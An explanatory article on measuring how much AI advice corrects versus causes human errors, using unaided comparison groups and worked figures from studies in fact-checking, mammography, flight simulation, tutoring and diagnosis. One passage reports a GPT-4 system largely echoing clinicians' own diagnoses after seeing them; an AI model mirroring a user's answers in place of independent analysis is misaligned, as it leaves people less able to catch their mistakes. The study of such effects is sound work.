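# Using a comparison group without AI to separate the errors AI advice corrects from the errors it causes

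## Why an error made with AI is not always an error caused by AI

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system offers an answer or a warning and a person makes the final decision. Radiologists read scans this way, and students and office workers do much the same when they ask a chatbot a question before answering it themselves. Because the advice is sometimes wrong, it can cause errors as well as correct them. To estimate how often it does each, researchers compare people who have the advice with people who answer the same questions without it.

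A comparison group without AI is necessary because people also make mistakes on their own. Someone who gives a wrong answer after reading wrong AI advice might have given the same answer without it. A common definition of over-reliance ignores this possibility. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice, which includes both people who would have made the same mistake alone and people who gave up a right answer to follow the advice.

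In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave, two researchers at the Wharton School, gave people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. They randomly assigned 121 people to work alone and 238 to a group that could consult a chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but hidden instructions determined whether it gave the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, so the model's own ability hardly mattered. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

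That figure overstates the harm the chatbot did, because people who had no chatbot got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to fall for anyway. In every hundred attempts at a puzzle for which the chatbot would give a wrong answer, people consulted it about 53 times and adopted its answer about 42 times. They made 68 or 69 errors in all, including those they made without consulting it, while the group without a chatbot made about 54. The wrong advice therefore accounts for a net excess of about 14 errors, a third of the 42 one would get by counting every wrong answer that people adopted.

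### The answer nobody can observe

*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) uses a counterfactual test, under which the AI caused a decision if the decision would have been different without it. If a clinician misses a cancer while using image-reading software, the software caused the miss only if the clinician would have found the cancer unaided. Such a miss is an induced error, an answer that is wrong with the AI but would have been right without it. The hospital's records do not distinguish it from a miss that would have happened anyway. A corrected error is the reverse of an induced error, an answer that is right with the AI but would have been wrong without it.

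In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) express this in statistical terms. Each case has two potential decisions, one the person would make with the recommendation and one they would make without it, and only one of them happens. Asking the same person twice doesn't fully solve this problem, because they have already seen the question when they give their second answer.

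Random assignment solves this problem for groups. Researchers randomly assign participants to an aided arm, which has AI advice shown or available, or an unaided arm, which answers without it. Because only chance separates the arms at the start, both should contain skilled, careless and well-informed people in similar proportions, and any accidental imbalance tends to shrink as the groups grow. The unaided arm's accuracy therefore estimates how accurate the aided arm would have been without AI. It does not show how any particular person in the aided arm would have answered alone.

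People in both arms judge the same items. An item is one question, case or claim with a known right answer. It is AI-correct if the AI's advice on it is right and AI-wrong if the advice is wrong. The label applies in both arms, even though people in one arm never see the advice, so that we can measure how well unaided people do on the items where the AI is wrong.

Researchers can also randomize cases instead of people. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received a recommendation at a randomly chosen subset of bail hearings. The recommendation (release on a signature, or demand cash bail) came from a fixed scoring formula, which is much simpler than current AI. The judge's decision matched the recommendation at 75.5% of the hearings where the judge saw it and at 69.9% of the hearings where the judge did not. Showing the recommendation therefore added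 5.6 percentage points of agreement, and looking only at the 75.5% figure would make the judge seem to rely on the formula much more heavily. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states the general rule that when a person's own judgment and the advice coincide, nobody can infer reliance from the final answer.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on judgments about tutoring, measured over-reliance as the share of answers that were wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. It computed this share for every group, including a control group that saw no AI suggestions. The control group could not have over-relied on the AI, so its figure is the unaided error rate on items where the AI's suggestion was wrong, which is the baseline needed for comparison. This rate was significantly lower than the rates of the groups that saw suggestions, and only the difference can be attributed to the suggestions.

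Some studies compare accuracy under right and wrong advice without comparing either with unaided accuracy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment of this kind by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. This 60-point gap combines any accuracy gained from right suggestions with any lost to wrong ones. Shaw and Nave's study included an unaided arm, so the two effects can be separated. Accuracy in their aided arm was 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a gap of 39.5 points. The unaided arm scored 45.8%, so right advice added 25.2 points and wrong advice took away 14.3.

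### Mammograms that the computer missed

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) learned from experience that they needed a comparison group of readers working without the computer. Computer-aided detection software, a technology much older than today's AI, scanned a mammogram and marked areas that might show cancer. A human reader then decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. An earlier British trial with 50 readers had found no significant overall effect of the software on accuracy. Alberdi and colleagues had a narrower question, which was how often readers miss a cancer when the software has missed it too. The trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed.

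The researchers then assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, chosen to include many cancers the software had missed. The software had placed no marks on 9 of the cancers, had marked only places without the cancer on another 11, and had correctly marked the remaining 10. Twenty readers reviewed the set with the software's output and recalled 52% of the cancers on average. In the earlier trial, readers using the software had recalled 76%.

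The computer's misses may have misled the readers, or the cancers may have been hard to see. The researchers had picked these cancers because the software failed on them, and a person may well also miss a cancer too faint for the software to detect. The 20 readers' answers alone could not show which explanation was right. Alberdi and colleagues therefore recruited 19 other readers to judge the same mammograms without the computer. These readers found 68% of the cancers. The table sorts the results by what the software had done with each cancer, although the readers without the computer never saw its marks.

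| What the software had done | Cancers | Recalled by readers with the computer | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Marked only wrong places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked the cancer correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% |

Both explanations are partly right. Readers with the computer missed 79% of the unmarked cancers, and readers without it missed 54% of the same cancers. Someone who saw only the first figure might blame the software for every miss. If the two groups were comparable, roughly two thirds of the misses in the computer group would have happened anyway, and the software could be responsible for the remaining 25 percentage points.

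Six experienced readers went back over the 30 cancers knowing where each one was, and based on their judgments the researchers classed six as probably undetectable on a mammogram. Excluding those six raised the overall figures to 61% with the computer and 73% without it. For unmarked cancers, the figures became 33% and 54%. The difficulty of the cases had lowered both groups' figures, but it did not explain the gap between them.

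However, this conclusion depends heavily on the two groups being comparable. Alberdi and colleagues added the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random, which they say they would have preferred. They describe the groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers with the computer were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. All 20 readers with the computer had taken part in the earlier trial, where the software missed far fewer cancers, but only 11 of the other 19 had. The materials also differed slightly, since readers with the computer wrote on a printed copy of the mammogram and the others wrote on a blank diagram.

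The bottom row of the table shows that readers with the computer did nine points worse on correctly marked cancers, although a correct mark should help or at worst do nothing. The difference was not statistically significant, and with ten cancers it may be due to chance. But it could also arise if the group with the computer simply contained readers who were more reluctant to recall anyone. The results for healthy women are consistent with this explanation. Readers with the computer correctly decided not to recall 90% of healthy women, against 86% for readers without it (again not a significant difference), and they recalled fewer healthy women even where the software had placed false marks. The computer could have made readers recall fewer women in every category, or the two groups could already have differed. Random assignment would have made the second explanation much less plausible.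 The 25-point gap on unmarked cancers is therefore good evidence that missing marks misled some readers, but not a reliable estimate of how many.

### Automation bias in a flight simulator

Psychologists had already used a comparison group in the laboratory. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The study was about automation bias, which Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues later defined, in the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, as making more errors with a computerized aid than without one.

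Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had the automated aid. The researchers told those students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid announced 88 correctly, failed to announce 6, and gave a false instruction on 6 more. On the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The objection about hard cases does not apply here, because students watching the gauges for themselves caught nearly everything. The report says that the researchers manipulated access to the aid but does not explicitly say that they assigned it at random. Even so, the difference is so large that it is hard to attribute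 to differences between the two groups of students.

On the 88 events that the aid announced correctly, the students who had it made 83.03 correct responses and the others made 71.85. Over all 100 events, the aided students made 88.67 and the others made 83.68. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, participants without automation outperformed those with it, but in the NASA report this is true only for the events on which the aid failed. The aided students made about 11 more correct responses where the aid was right, about 2 fewer where it was silent, and about 4 fewer where its instruction was false, for a net gain of about 5. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the aid was modestly useful and would not learn that it had also produced errors that unaided students hardly ever made.

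An average over all items can hide effects that pull in opposite directions, so the method keeps AI-correct and AI-wrong items apart and needs four group averages:

- the accuracy of the unaided arm on AI-correct items;
- the accuracy of the aided arm on AI-correct items;
- the accuracy of the unaided arm on AI-wrong items;
- the accuracy of the aided arm on AI-wrong items.

In the simulator these were about 82%, 94%, 97% and 59%, if one counts only the unannounced events as AI-wrong. (The first pair and the second pair do not share a yardstick: on the unannounced events any response at all counted as noticing, while on the others the response had to be correct.)

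Shaw and Nave needed only a single unaided accuracy figure because they varied at random whether the chatbot was right on a given puzzle, so the same puzzles appeared in both the AI-correct and AI-wrong conditions. Real systems rarely fail at random. When Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the British trial for their handbook chapter, they found that the software tended to miss the cancers that readers also missed unaided. Where that happens, unaided accuracy is lower on AI-wrong items than on AI-correct ones. Comparing the aided arm's results on AI-wrong items with the unaided average for all items would then count errors caused by the items' difficulty as errors caused by the advice.

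## Calculating the errors removed and the errors added

Each of the four group averages needs a symbol. On AI-correct items, h1 is the accuracy of the unaided arm and a1 is the accuracy of the aided arm. On AI-wrong items the same two accuracies are h0 and a0. The letter q stands for the share of items on which the AI is right. Two subtractions then give the quantities of interest:

- net benefit, B = a1 − h1, the accuracy gained on AI-correct items;
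- net harm, H = h0 − a0, the accuracy lost on AI-wrong items.

The subtraction for H runs in the opposite order, so a positive number means that wrong advice made people less accurate. B and H are both net figures. If right advice leads ten people to the right answer and two others away from it, B reflects a net gain of eight.

To get the effect on all items together, weight each kind of item by how common it is. Overall accuracy is q × h1 + (1 − q) × h0 in the unaided arm and q × a1 + (1 − q) × a0 in the aided arm. Subtracting the first from the second gives

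overall effect = qB − (1 − q)H.

The advice removes 100qB errors per hundred items and adds 100(1 − q)H. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a net harm of 40 points on the items it gets wrong adds only two errors per hundred items, and a net benefit of three points on the items it gets right is enough to outweigh that.

### A worked example from 2023

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, reported all four averages. Their AI was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations out of date, so the results are history, but the arithmetic is the same for any system. They took 200 claims, half of them true, from a collection whose writers had tried to fool other people using facts from Wikipedia. Sixteen people judged 20 claims each as true or false with nothing but the claim in front of them. Sixteen others also read a short explanation by GPT-3.5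 that included its verdict. (Further groups got other kinds of help, such as Wikipedia passages.)

GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of the claims. On those claims, accuracy was 61% without the explanation and 87% with it, so B is 26 points. On the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong, accuracy was 49% without the explanation and 35% with it, so H is 14 points. The table converts these figures into errors per hundred claims.

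| Claims | Errors without advice | Errors with advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 that GPT-3.5 got right | 30.4 | 10.1 | −20.3 |
| 22 that GPT-3.5 got wrong | 11.2 | 14.3 | +3.1 |
| All 100 | 41.6 | 24.4 | −17.2 |

The advice removed about 20 errors and added about 3, a gain of 17 points. However, Si and colleagues reported overall accuracies of 59% without the explanation and 74% with it, a gain of only 15 points. Rounding can account for the difference between the reported 59% and the weighted sum of 58.4%. With the explanation, the weighted sum is 75.6%, and even the lowest accuracies that round to 87% and 35% would give 75.1%, so rounding cannot account for the reported 74%.

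The likely reason is that each person judged a different random selection of 20 claims. An average selection would include 4.4 claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, but some people would have seen more of these and others fewer, so the mix in each arm may not have been exactly 78 to 22. If AI-wrong claims made up 25% of what the aided people saw, their overall accuracy would be 74%, as reported. Averaging over people can also widen the gap, because someone who saw two AI-wrong claims then counts as much towards a0 as someone who saw seven. The 17-point figure estimates the effect over all 200 claims, while the 15-point figure describes the claims that people happened to draw. With 16 people in each arm, both figures are too imprecise for the difference to matter much.

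### The errors people would have made anyway

In the study by Si and colleagues, people who read GPT-3.5's explanations were wrong on 65% of the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong. Since the only possible answers were true and false, each of these wrong answers also agreed with the AI, so the usual definition would give an over-reliance rate of 65%. But people who judged the same claims without AI were wrong on 51% of them. The difference is 14 points, so nearly four fifths of the supposed over-reliance would have occurred without AI. Si and colleagues made this comparison themselves, and the 14-point difference supports their conclusion that wrong explanations misled people.

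Many researchers don't make the comparison. Of the 22 experiments covered by *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 13 reported an over-reliance rate, but only about five measured how the AI changed accuracy compared with having no advice.

The baseline can be large, as in the tutoring experiment in *AI Knows Best?*, where 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. Everyone worked through five conditions in varying order, one without AI and four with GPT-4's verdict, either alone or with some form of explanation. The unaided figures come from the same people at another point in the session, not from a separate group. Without AI, the "over-reliance" rate was already 52% for the tutors and 54% for the others. With GPT-4's verdict shown, it was 66% and 76%, so the verdict accounted for only 14 points of the tutors' rate and 22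 points of the others'.

The experiment's measure of under-reliance, the error rate when the AI's suggestion is right, also counts errors that people would make anyway. Without AI, tutors erred in 25% of these cases and the others in 22%, although they had no advice to ignore. The verdict lowered these rates to 21% and 13%, so B was 4.5 points for tutors and 8.9 for the others.

These numbers can also be used to check the formula, because in every condition each participant judged 16 items on which the AI was right and 4 on which it was wrong. For tutors, the formula gives 0.8 × 4.5 − 0.2 × 14.4, or 0.7 points, and their reported accuracy rose by 0.7 points, from 69.6% to 70.3%. For the others, it gives 2.7 points, against a reported rise of 2.8. The discrepancy found in the GPT-3.5 study does not appear here, where the mix of items is fixed. Per hundred items, GPT-4's verdict removed 3.6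 of the tutors' errors and added 2.9, so their overall accuracy barely changed.

When the mix of correct and incorrect AI answers is fixed, one can also use the formula to calculate a figure that a publication leaves out. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to identify two species of sparrow either alone or with one of several kinds of help from an image classifier. Everyone saw eight birds that the classifier identified correctly and two that it got wrong. People who saw only the classifier's answer were 85% accurate on the AI-correct birds, against 74% for people working alone. Over all ten birds, they were 79% accurate, against 73%. The 11-point benefit on the AI-correct birds should have raised overall accuracy by 8.8 points, but it rose by only 6, so the classifier's wrong answers must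 have lowered it by 2.8 points. Dividing by the 20% of birds that the classifier got wrong gives a net harm of 14 points on those birds.

That estimate is very rough. The published figures are whole percentages, and dividing by 0.2 multiplies their rounding errors by five, so the true difference could be from 5 to 23 points even before allowing for chance. Researchers should publish all four averages. Bogani and colleagues found that the 11-point gain on AI-correct birds was statistically significant and the 6-point overall gain was not. Someone who saw only the overall result might have concluded that the classifier's answers had no effect.

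### When to use points and when to use proportions

A gain of 26 points means something different when people start at 61% than when they start at 20%. Two relative measures take the starting point into account:

- B/(1 − h1), the share of unaided errors on AI-correct items that the advice removed;
- H/h0, the share of unaided right answers on AI-wrong items that the advice destroyed.

In the GPT-3.5 study, right explanations removed 26/39, or 67%, of the errors people made without AI, while wrong explanations turned 14/49, or 29%, of their right answers into errors. This qualifies Si and colleagues' suggestion that people trusted most of what they read. Participants' comments also fit a more favourable view of their judgment, since those who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself.

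Percentage points can mislead when two studies leave different amounts of room for change. If people without AI already get 95% of AI-correct items right, the advice can add only 5 points, even if everyone follows it. A small B then reflects this ceiling and doesn't show that people ignored the AI. AI-wrong items have a floor, because people who know almost nothing about a question have few right answers to lose.

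Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) worked close to that floor in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They selected questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had little confidence, and people alone got 28.4% right. Other participants saw the model's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. Their accuracy was 17.4 percentage points higher where the model was right and 5.3 points higher where it was wrong, though the second difference was not statistically significant. H is therefore −5.3. This is weak evidence that people are good at resisting GPT-5-mini's mistakes, because they had little accuracy to lose. Showing two answers may also have helped, because the second could be right when the first was wrong.

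Two studies can rank differently depending on whether harm is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of what people would have caught unaided. In Skitka's flight simulator, participants noticed 97% of unannounced events without the aid and 59% with it. In the mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, participants recalled 46% of unmarked cancers without the computer and 21% with it. The simulator's aid did more harm in points (38 against 25), but the mammography software did more as a proportion (54% against 39%). Points are the better measure for people affected by the errors, because they count missed events and missed cancers. Proportions are more useful for comparing how strongly people respond to advice when their unaided accuracy differs.

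But the proportion of errors removed is unreliable when people make few errors without advice. Suppose advice raises accuracy from 98% to 99% on one question and from 40% to 52% on another. It removes half of the errors on the first and a fifth of those on the second, an average of 35%. If a hundred people answered both questions, they would make 62 errors in total without advice, and advice would remove 13 of them, or 21%. The average is higher because it gives both questions equal weight, although only one of the 13 corrected answers comes from the first.

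Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Beyond AI advice*, which reanalysed ten datasets, mostly with image classifiers and other systems from before 2025. In datasets where one group had advice and another did not, they calculated the two proportions for each case and then averaged each over the cases. If everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI, the denominator was zero, and they entered zero for the proportion. This lowers the average, as if people had rejected advice they did not need. They also entered zero wherever the aided group had moved away from the advice. With few people per case, some of these movements are due to chance, and removing them while keeping most of the chance movements towards the advice raises the average. It is safer to average accuracy over the cases first and divide afterwards.

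B and H are net figures, so neither proportion is the share of individual people whom the advice persuaded. Half of the experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used measures that look similar, called relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. These record changes of mind directly, but they require each person to commit to an answer before seeing the advice and to answer again afterwards.

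### How accurate the AI has to be

The advice helps overall as long as qB is larger than (1 − q)H. Setting the two equal and solving for q gives the break-even accuracy:

break-even q = H/(B + H).

For the GPT-3.5 study, this is 14/40, or 35%. If B and H stayed the same, people would have done better with the explanations than without them as long as GPT-3.5 was right on more than 35% of claims. It was right on 78%, well above that threshold.

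Equivalently, advice leaves overall accuracy unchanged when H is q/(1 − q) times as large as B. For an AI that is right 75% of the time, this means people lose three points of accuracy on AI-wrong items for each point they gain on AI-correct ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses this three-to-one ratio to compare several ways of presenting advice. From one presentation to another, people actually lost 0.88 points on AI-wrong items for each point they gained on AI-correct ones. This is close to the one-to-one ratio expected if people simply agreed with the AI more often on every item, whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy can therefore improve without anyone becoming better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

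The break-even point varies widely between studies. In the table, B, H and the overall effect are in percentage points. The figures for Berger and colleagues come from subtracting their published comparisons, and the tutoring experiment's figures are for GPT-4's verdict without an explanation.

| Study | AI accuracy | B | H | Overall effect | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 78% | 26 | 14 | +17 | 35% |
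| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 77% | 5.5 | 5.3 | +3.0 | 49% |
| *AI Knows Best?*, people recruited online | 80% | 8.9 | 21.9 | +2.7 | 71% |
| *AI Knows Best?*, tutors | 80% | 4.5 | 14.4 | +0.7 | 76% |

All these systems were about equally accurate, but the tutors' AI was only just accurate enough to be worth showing to them. If H is zero or negative while B is positive, as in the experiment with GPT-5-mini, there is no break-even point, and the advice helps at any accuracy above zero.

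B and H measure how people behaved with one AI at one level of accuracy, so the break-even figure is not a reliable standard for deploying a system. People who notice that an AI has become less reliable will probably follow it less. If B and H shrank in the same proportion, the break-even accuracy would stay the same and the advice would matter less either way, but there is no reason to expect that. Suppose a better AI led the people in the GPT-3.5 study to stop looking for contradictions, so that wrong explanations turned 67% of right answers into errors, equal to the proportion of errors that right explanations corrected. H would rise from 14 to 33 points, and the break-even accuracy from 35% to 56%. At the other extreme, people who knew that an adviser was right on only 35% of true-or-false claims could do well by believing the opposite of its advice.

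There is good evidence that trust shifts with experience. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical of its later advice. Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use. Most published values of B and H therefore average over any learning during the experiment, and may not describe people who have used the system for a year.

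Even if people's trust stayed the same, a change in the AI's accuracy would change which items are AI-correct and AI-wrong. An improved model might fail only on the hardest of the items it used to get wrong, where unaided people also do badly. That would lower h0 and leave fewer correct answers for wrong advice to overturn. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) addresses a related problem with a mathematical model of a person who combines their own information with the AI's but neglects the overlap between the two. If the overlap is less than half, advice helps however weak the AI is. If it is more than half, a weak AI makes the person worse, and the greater the overlap, the better the AI must be before it helps. In this model, no single break-even accuracy applies to everyone, because the same AI may duplicate what an expert knows but give a beginner new information.

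The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. If adding an error does c times as much harm as removing one prevents, the break-even accuracy becomes cH/(B + cH). With c at 5, the break-even accuracy for the GPT-3.5 study rises from 35% to 73%. With c at about 6.6, it reaches 78%, which was GPT-3.5's actual accuracy, so the advice has no net benefit. Such ratios are quite possible in medicine, where missing a cancer is usually much worse than recalling a healthy woman for another test.

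Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore argue that researchers should measure poor use of advice by how much it reduces the payoff. They distinguish the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it on the wrong items. When they reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions, they found that people had followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced the payoff very little. Most of the loss came from failing to tell when the AI was the better guide, so simply persuading people to trust it less would have recovered little of it.

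The calculation can also include time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses results from an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants worked with GPT-4, a model from 2023, on a task chosen to be beyond its abilities. Consultants without GPT-4 were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those who had GPT-4 and some guidance on using it were right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so GPT-4 saved time overall only if catching and undoing each additional wrong answer took less than 47 minutes of a consultant's time. That is longer than the unaided consultants needed for the entire task, but it is not much time to find a mistake in finished advice and repair what the client has done because of it.

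## Choosing what the comparison group gets

Net benefit and net harm both depend on what the comparison group can use. Its members may have only the question, the books and websites they would normally consult, or a substitute that the researchers chose because it does a similar job to the AI. The same AI can look very useful compared with one of these and barely useful compared with another.

### No help, the usual tools or a search engine

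Giving the comparison group no help shows how advice changes people's own judgment. But it overstates the AI's benefit if people would normally look the answer up, and few people would rely on memory to check a claim about the moons of Neptune. Si and colleagues therefore had another 16 people read ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim, selected by a retrieval program, as a stand-in for a search engine. These people were right on 79% of the claims that GPT-3.5 got right and 54% of the claims it got wrong, compared with 61% and 49% for people with no help.

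If the group that read Wikipedia passages is the comparison group, B falls from 26 points to 8 and H rises from 14 to 19. The last row of the table uses another group, which had both the passages and GPT-3.5's explanation and scored 87% and 43%.

| Comparison | B | H | Overall effect | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation against no help | 26 | 14 | +17 | 35% |
| Explanation against passages | 8 | 19 | +2 | 70% |
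| Explanation plus passages against passages | 8 | 11 | +4 | 58% |

The passages alone account for 18 of the 26 points that the explanations seemed to add on AI-correct claims. GPT-3.5's accuracy of 78% is only a little above the break-even point here. The remaining benefit of the explanations was mostly speed, since people took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.53 minutes with the passages.

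The second row is relevant to replacing a search page with a chatbot, and the third to adding a chatbot to the search page. But with 16 people in each group, the difference between a net harm of 19 points and one of 11 could easily be due to chance.

A substitute can also share the AI's weaknesses. GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs, and having them raised its accuracy from 59.5% to 78%. It was right on 67.6% of claims when the paragraphs lacked some of the necessary evidence, and on 80.4% otherwise. One can calculate from these figures that the evidence was incomplete for about 27% of the AI-wrong claims and 16% of the AI-correct ones. People with a real search engine could have looked further and might have done better than 54% on the AI-wrong claims, which would have made the net harm of the explanations even larger.

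Medical researchers usually let the comparison group keep its normal tools, because a hospital wants to know what the AI would add to them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared doctors who had a language model with doctors who had conventional resources. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a similar trial of 58 physicians in Pakistan, who diagnosed written cases. Those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, and those who could also consult a language model scored 71.4%.

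This choice is becoming harder to define, because AI is now a tool people normally use. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 27 of the 70 clinicians already used generative AI at least once a week. Conventional resources in that trial meant medical databases and Google, without AI. Banning AI in the comparison group changes how people normally work, but allowing it means the group no longer shows how they perform without AI. Banning chatbots may not be enough to keep AI out if the search engine displays an AI-written answer above its results. Researchers need to state exactly what they allowed and check what people used.

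Another option is to give the comparison group a human adviser. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity after talking to ChatGPT, to another person or to nobody. Comparing the ChatGPT group with the group that talked to a person, rather than the group that talked to nobody, largely removes the effect of discussing the decision at all.

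### Why correct advice cannot replace no advice

Some trials, like the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, compare right advice with wrong advice and have no unaided arm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could all consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations on three cases contained deliberate errors. These physicians averaged 73.3% and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

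When one group gets right advice and another gets wrong advice on the same items, both would have had the same unaided accuracy, h. The difference between them is

a1 − a0 = (a1 − h) + (h − a0) = B + H.

The unaided accuracy, h, cancels out of the difference between the two groups. Suppose the groups did equally well on the three cases where their recommendations were identical. The whole difference then came from the other three cases, where it must have been about 28 points. If physicians without AI would have scored 28 points below the group with error-free advice on those cases, the errors failed to help but did no harm. If they would have scored as well as that group, the errors lowered accuracy by the full 28 points. Physicians who received erroneous advice may also have trusted the correct recommendations less, in which case some of the difference came from the unaltered cases.

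According to the abstract, erroneous recommendations significantly degrade diagnostic performance. That is true compared with error-free recommendations, but a hospital deciding whether to introduce an AI needs to know how its doctors would do without one. The size of the difference also depends on how many physicians looked at the advice. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference is the effect of offering physicians flawed advice, whether or not they consulted it.

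The other trial in Pakistan can't supply the missing baseline. Physicians with AI scored 71.4% in that trial and 84.9% in this one, so the cases, the physicians, the marking or the way the physicians used the AI must have differed considerably. Physicians without AI scored 42.6% in the other trial, but that doesn't show that even the flawed recommendations in this one were much better than none. Only an unaided arm in this trial could have separated B from H, as in experiments that randomly assign correct, wrong and no advice.

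### Asking for an answer before showing the advice

Many researchers ask each person for one answer before the AI advice and another after it, so that each person serves as their own comparison. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this procedure and describes it as widely adopted in research on AI-assisted decisions. Because both answers come from the same person, differences in skill between people matter much less.

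Comparing each clinician's answers before and after AI advice also shows how many marks clinicians gained and lost, whereas comparing the averages of two separate groups shows only the net change. Everett and colleagues had 43 clinicians diagnose cases with conventional resources and then revise their answers after seeing the output of a customized version of GPT-4. The researchers gave the final diagnosis and proposed next steps a combined mark out of four. The mark rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These counts add up to 147, one more than the number of cases reported.) The clinicians gained 102 marks and lost 13, a net improvement of about 15% of the marks available.

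However, some of those changes might have happened without the AI. People who look at a case again may correct their own mistakes, or change a right answer to a wrong one. To separate the effect of the advice from the effect of a second look, researchers need a control group that also answers twice, with no advice in between. People who know that help is coming may also put less effort into their first answer than people who have only one chance.

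Committing to an answer before seeing AI advice can change how people use the advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarizes studies in which experts who decided first used an AI's advice less, even when the AI was more accurate than they were. It also cites studies in which people over-relied on the AI more often when they saw its recommendation first.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) randomly varied whether people first judged a case before or after seeing an AI's assessment. The 150 participants judged from witness statements whether defendants were likely to be guilty, and the fictitious AI was wrong on the last of three cases. On that case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the assessment were right at first, and 43.2% were right after seeing it. Among people who saw the assessment before judging, 34.2%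 were right. The estimated net harm is therefore 23 points when comparing the same people's two answers, and 32 points when comparing the separate groups.

The nine-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and it almost disappeared in a second experiment with 260 people. In that experiment, 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of those who saw the AI first were right on all three cases the AI got wrong when they could see its assessment. Judging first may therefore have little effect on this task. But Agudo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on choosing food ingredients in which judging first made people more accurate when the AI was wrong. If the real system will show its advice immediately, it is safest for the experiment to show it immediately too.

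Asking clinicians for their own answer first can also change the AI's advice. Everett and colleagues had clinicians paste their first answers into the AI system. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, but in a sample of these cases its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If the AI repeats a clinician's mistakes, the clinician has less chance to correct them.

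When people judge many items in a row, only their first answer to the first item, given before they see any advice, is certain to be free of the AI's influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* notes that repeated use of an AI could alter the answers people give before seeing its next piece of advice.

### People who keep making the AI's mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, measured how much an AI's advice can still influence people once they no longer receive it. Participants examined images of tissue with dark and light cells and decided whether each sample showed a fictitious disease, based on which colour was in the majority. A simulated AI labelled most samples correctly but always mislabelled one type, in which the cells were split 40 to 60.

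In the third experiment, 197 people judged 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it. The researchers randomly assigned the order. The table gives the error rates on the samples that the AI always got wrong.

| Order | First 40 samples | Next 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI, then without it | 37% | 33% |
| Without the AI, then with it | 7% | 37% |

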